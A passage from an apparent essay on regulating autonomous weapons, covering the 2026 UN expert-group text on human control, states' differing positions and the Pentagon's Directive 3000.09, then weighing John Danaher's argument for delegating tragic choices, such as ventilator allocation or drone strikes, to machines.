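The group adopted a weaker version by consensus in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that this version still affirms the need for human control and judgement but no longer mentions predictability, reliability or ethical considerations. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The text still addresses risk, and the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that it contains a broad range of measures to reduce it (transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting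 Parties*). These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

The delegates disagreed about what control means. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, records Singapore's objection that constant human control would contradict the idea of autonomy. In air defence, a missile may arrive within seconds, which is too fast for anyone to intervene usefully. Israel argued that people can exercise judgement when they design a weapon, plan a mission or activate the system. The ICRC agreed that the law does not always require direct control over the weapon, but said that humans must control its effects in each specific attack. Another United Nations transcript records that, hours before the group adopted the text, Türkiye said it did not read the text as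 requiring constant direct control or as creating a new legal standard.

An officer could therefore comply with the text by judging the likely effects in advance and limiting where and for how long the drone may search for targets. Sparrow might accept that, but Heyns probably would not. The text also treats human control as a means of complying with the law. Without the reference to ethical considerations, it offers little support to anyone who thinks a person should decide even when a machine would comply with the law better.

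The Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the laws of war aim to prevent. Russia's position resembles Simpson and Müller's, except that theirs includes a regulator.

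The United States prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the country sought flexibility in the September text on how people exercise judgement. The Pentagon revised its own policy, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack. It also requires rigorous testing and design that makes failures less likely and less harmful. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

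| Text | Does it require low risk? | Does it require human control? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' draft, July 2026 | Yes, including predictability and reliability | Yes |
| Experts' final text, September 2026 | Yes, but in vaguer terms | Yes, though states disagree about how much |
| ICRC's proposals | Yes, with a ban on targeting people | Yes, over the effects of each attack |
| Pentagon directive, 2023 version | Yes, through testing and design | "Appropriate" human judgement |
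| Review Conference mandate, November 2026 | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

None of these texts is known to include a tolerance level of the kind Simpson and Müller propose. Only the ICRC's proposals would rule out the drone simply because it chooses which people to kill.

### Tragic choices

John Danaher argued in 2022 that it can sometimes be better to leave a terrible decision to a machine. Some choices are tragic because important moral considerations conflict and nobody can satisfy them all. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who have equally strong claims to it and will die without it. Whichever patient she chooses, she may feel for years that she failed the other.

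Danaher describes three ways people cope with tragic choices. They can persuade themselves that the choice was not really tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with the psychological burden. Handing it to another person only moves that burden. A machine feels no anguish, so delegating to it does less psychological harm, which is why Danaher sometimes welcomes a responsibility gap.

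The argument applies to fewer cases than it might seem. If one patient has a much better chance of survival, a machine that cannot reliably detect this has a control gap. If the patients' claims are equal, the hospital could toss a coin, which is cheaper and easier to explain to the families. A machine is most useful when sorting the patients takes more time or information than the doctor has.

The hospital's managers still have to decide how the machine will choose. Theirs is also a tragic choice, though perhaps an easier one to bear, because they can make it calmly and in public, before they know which patients it will affect. They should accept responsibility for the rule, even if nobody is responsible for two patients needing the same ventilator.

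The anguish of choosing between two patients also gives a doctor a powerful motive to demand more ventilators. If the machine makes these choices every week without anyone noticing, the shortage may come to seem normal. The hospital could guard against this by reporting each choice to the people who control its budget.

Danaher's argument is even weaker for the drone. An army deciding whether to fire on a particular soldier often doesn't face a choice between two equal claims, because it could hold its fire. Some soldiers suffer terribly from having killed, and sparing them that is a real benefit. But their reluctance to kill also protects people on the other side, including those they could legally shoot.
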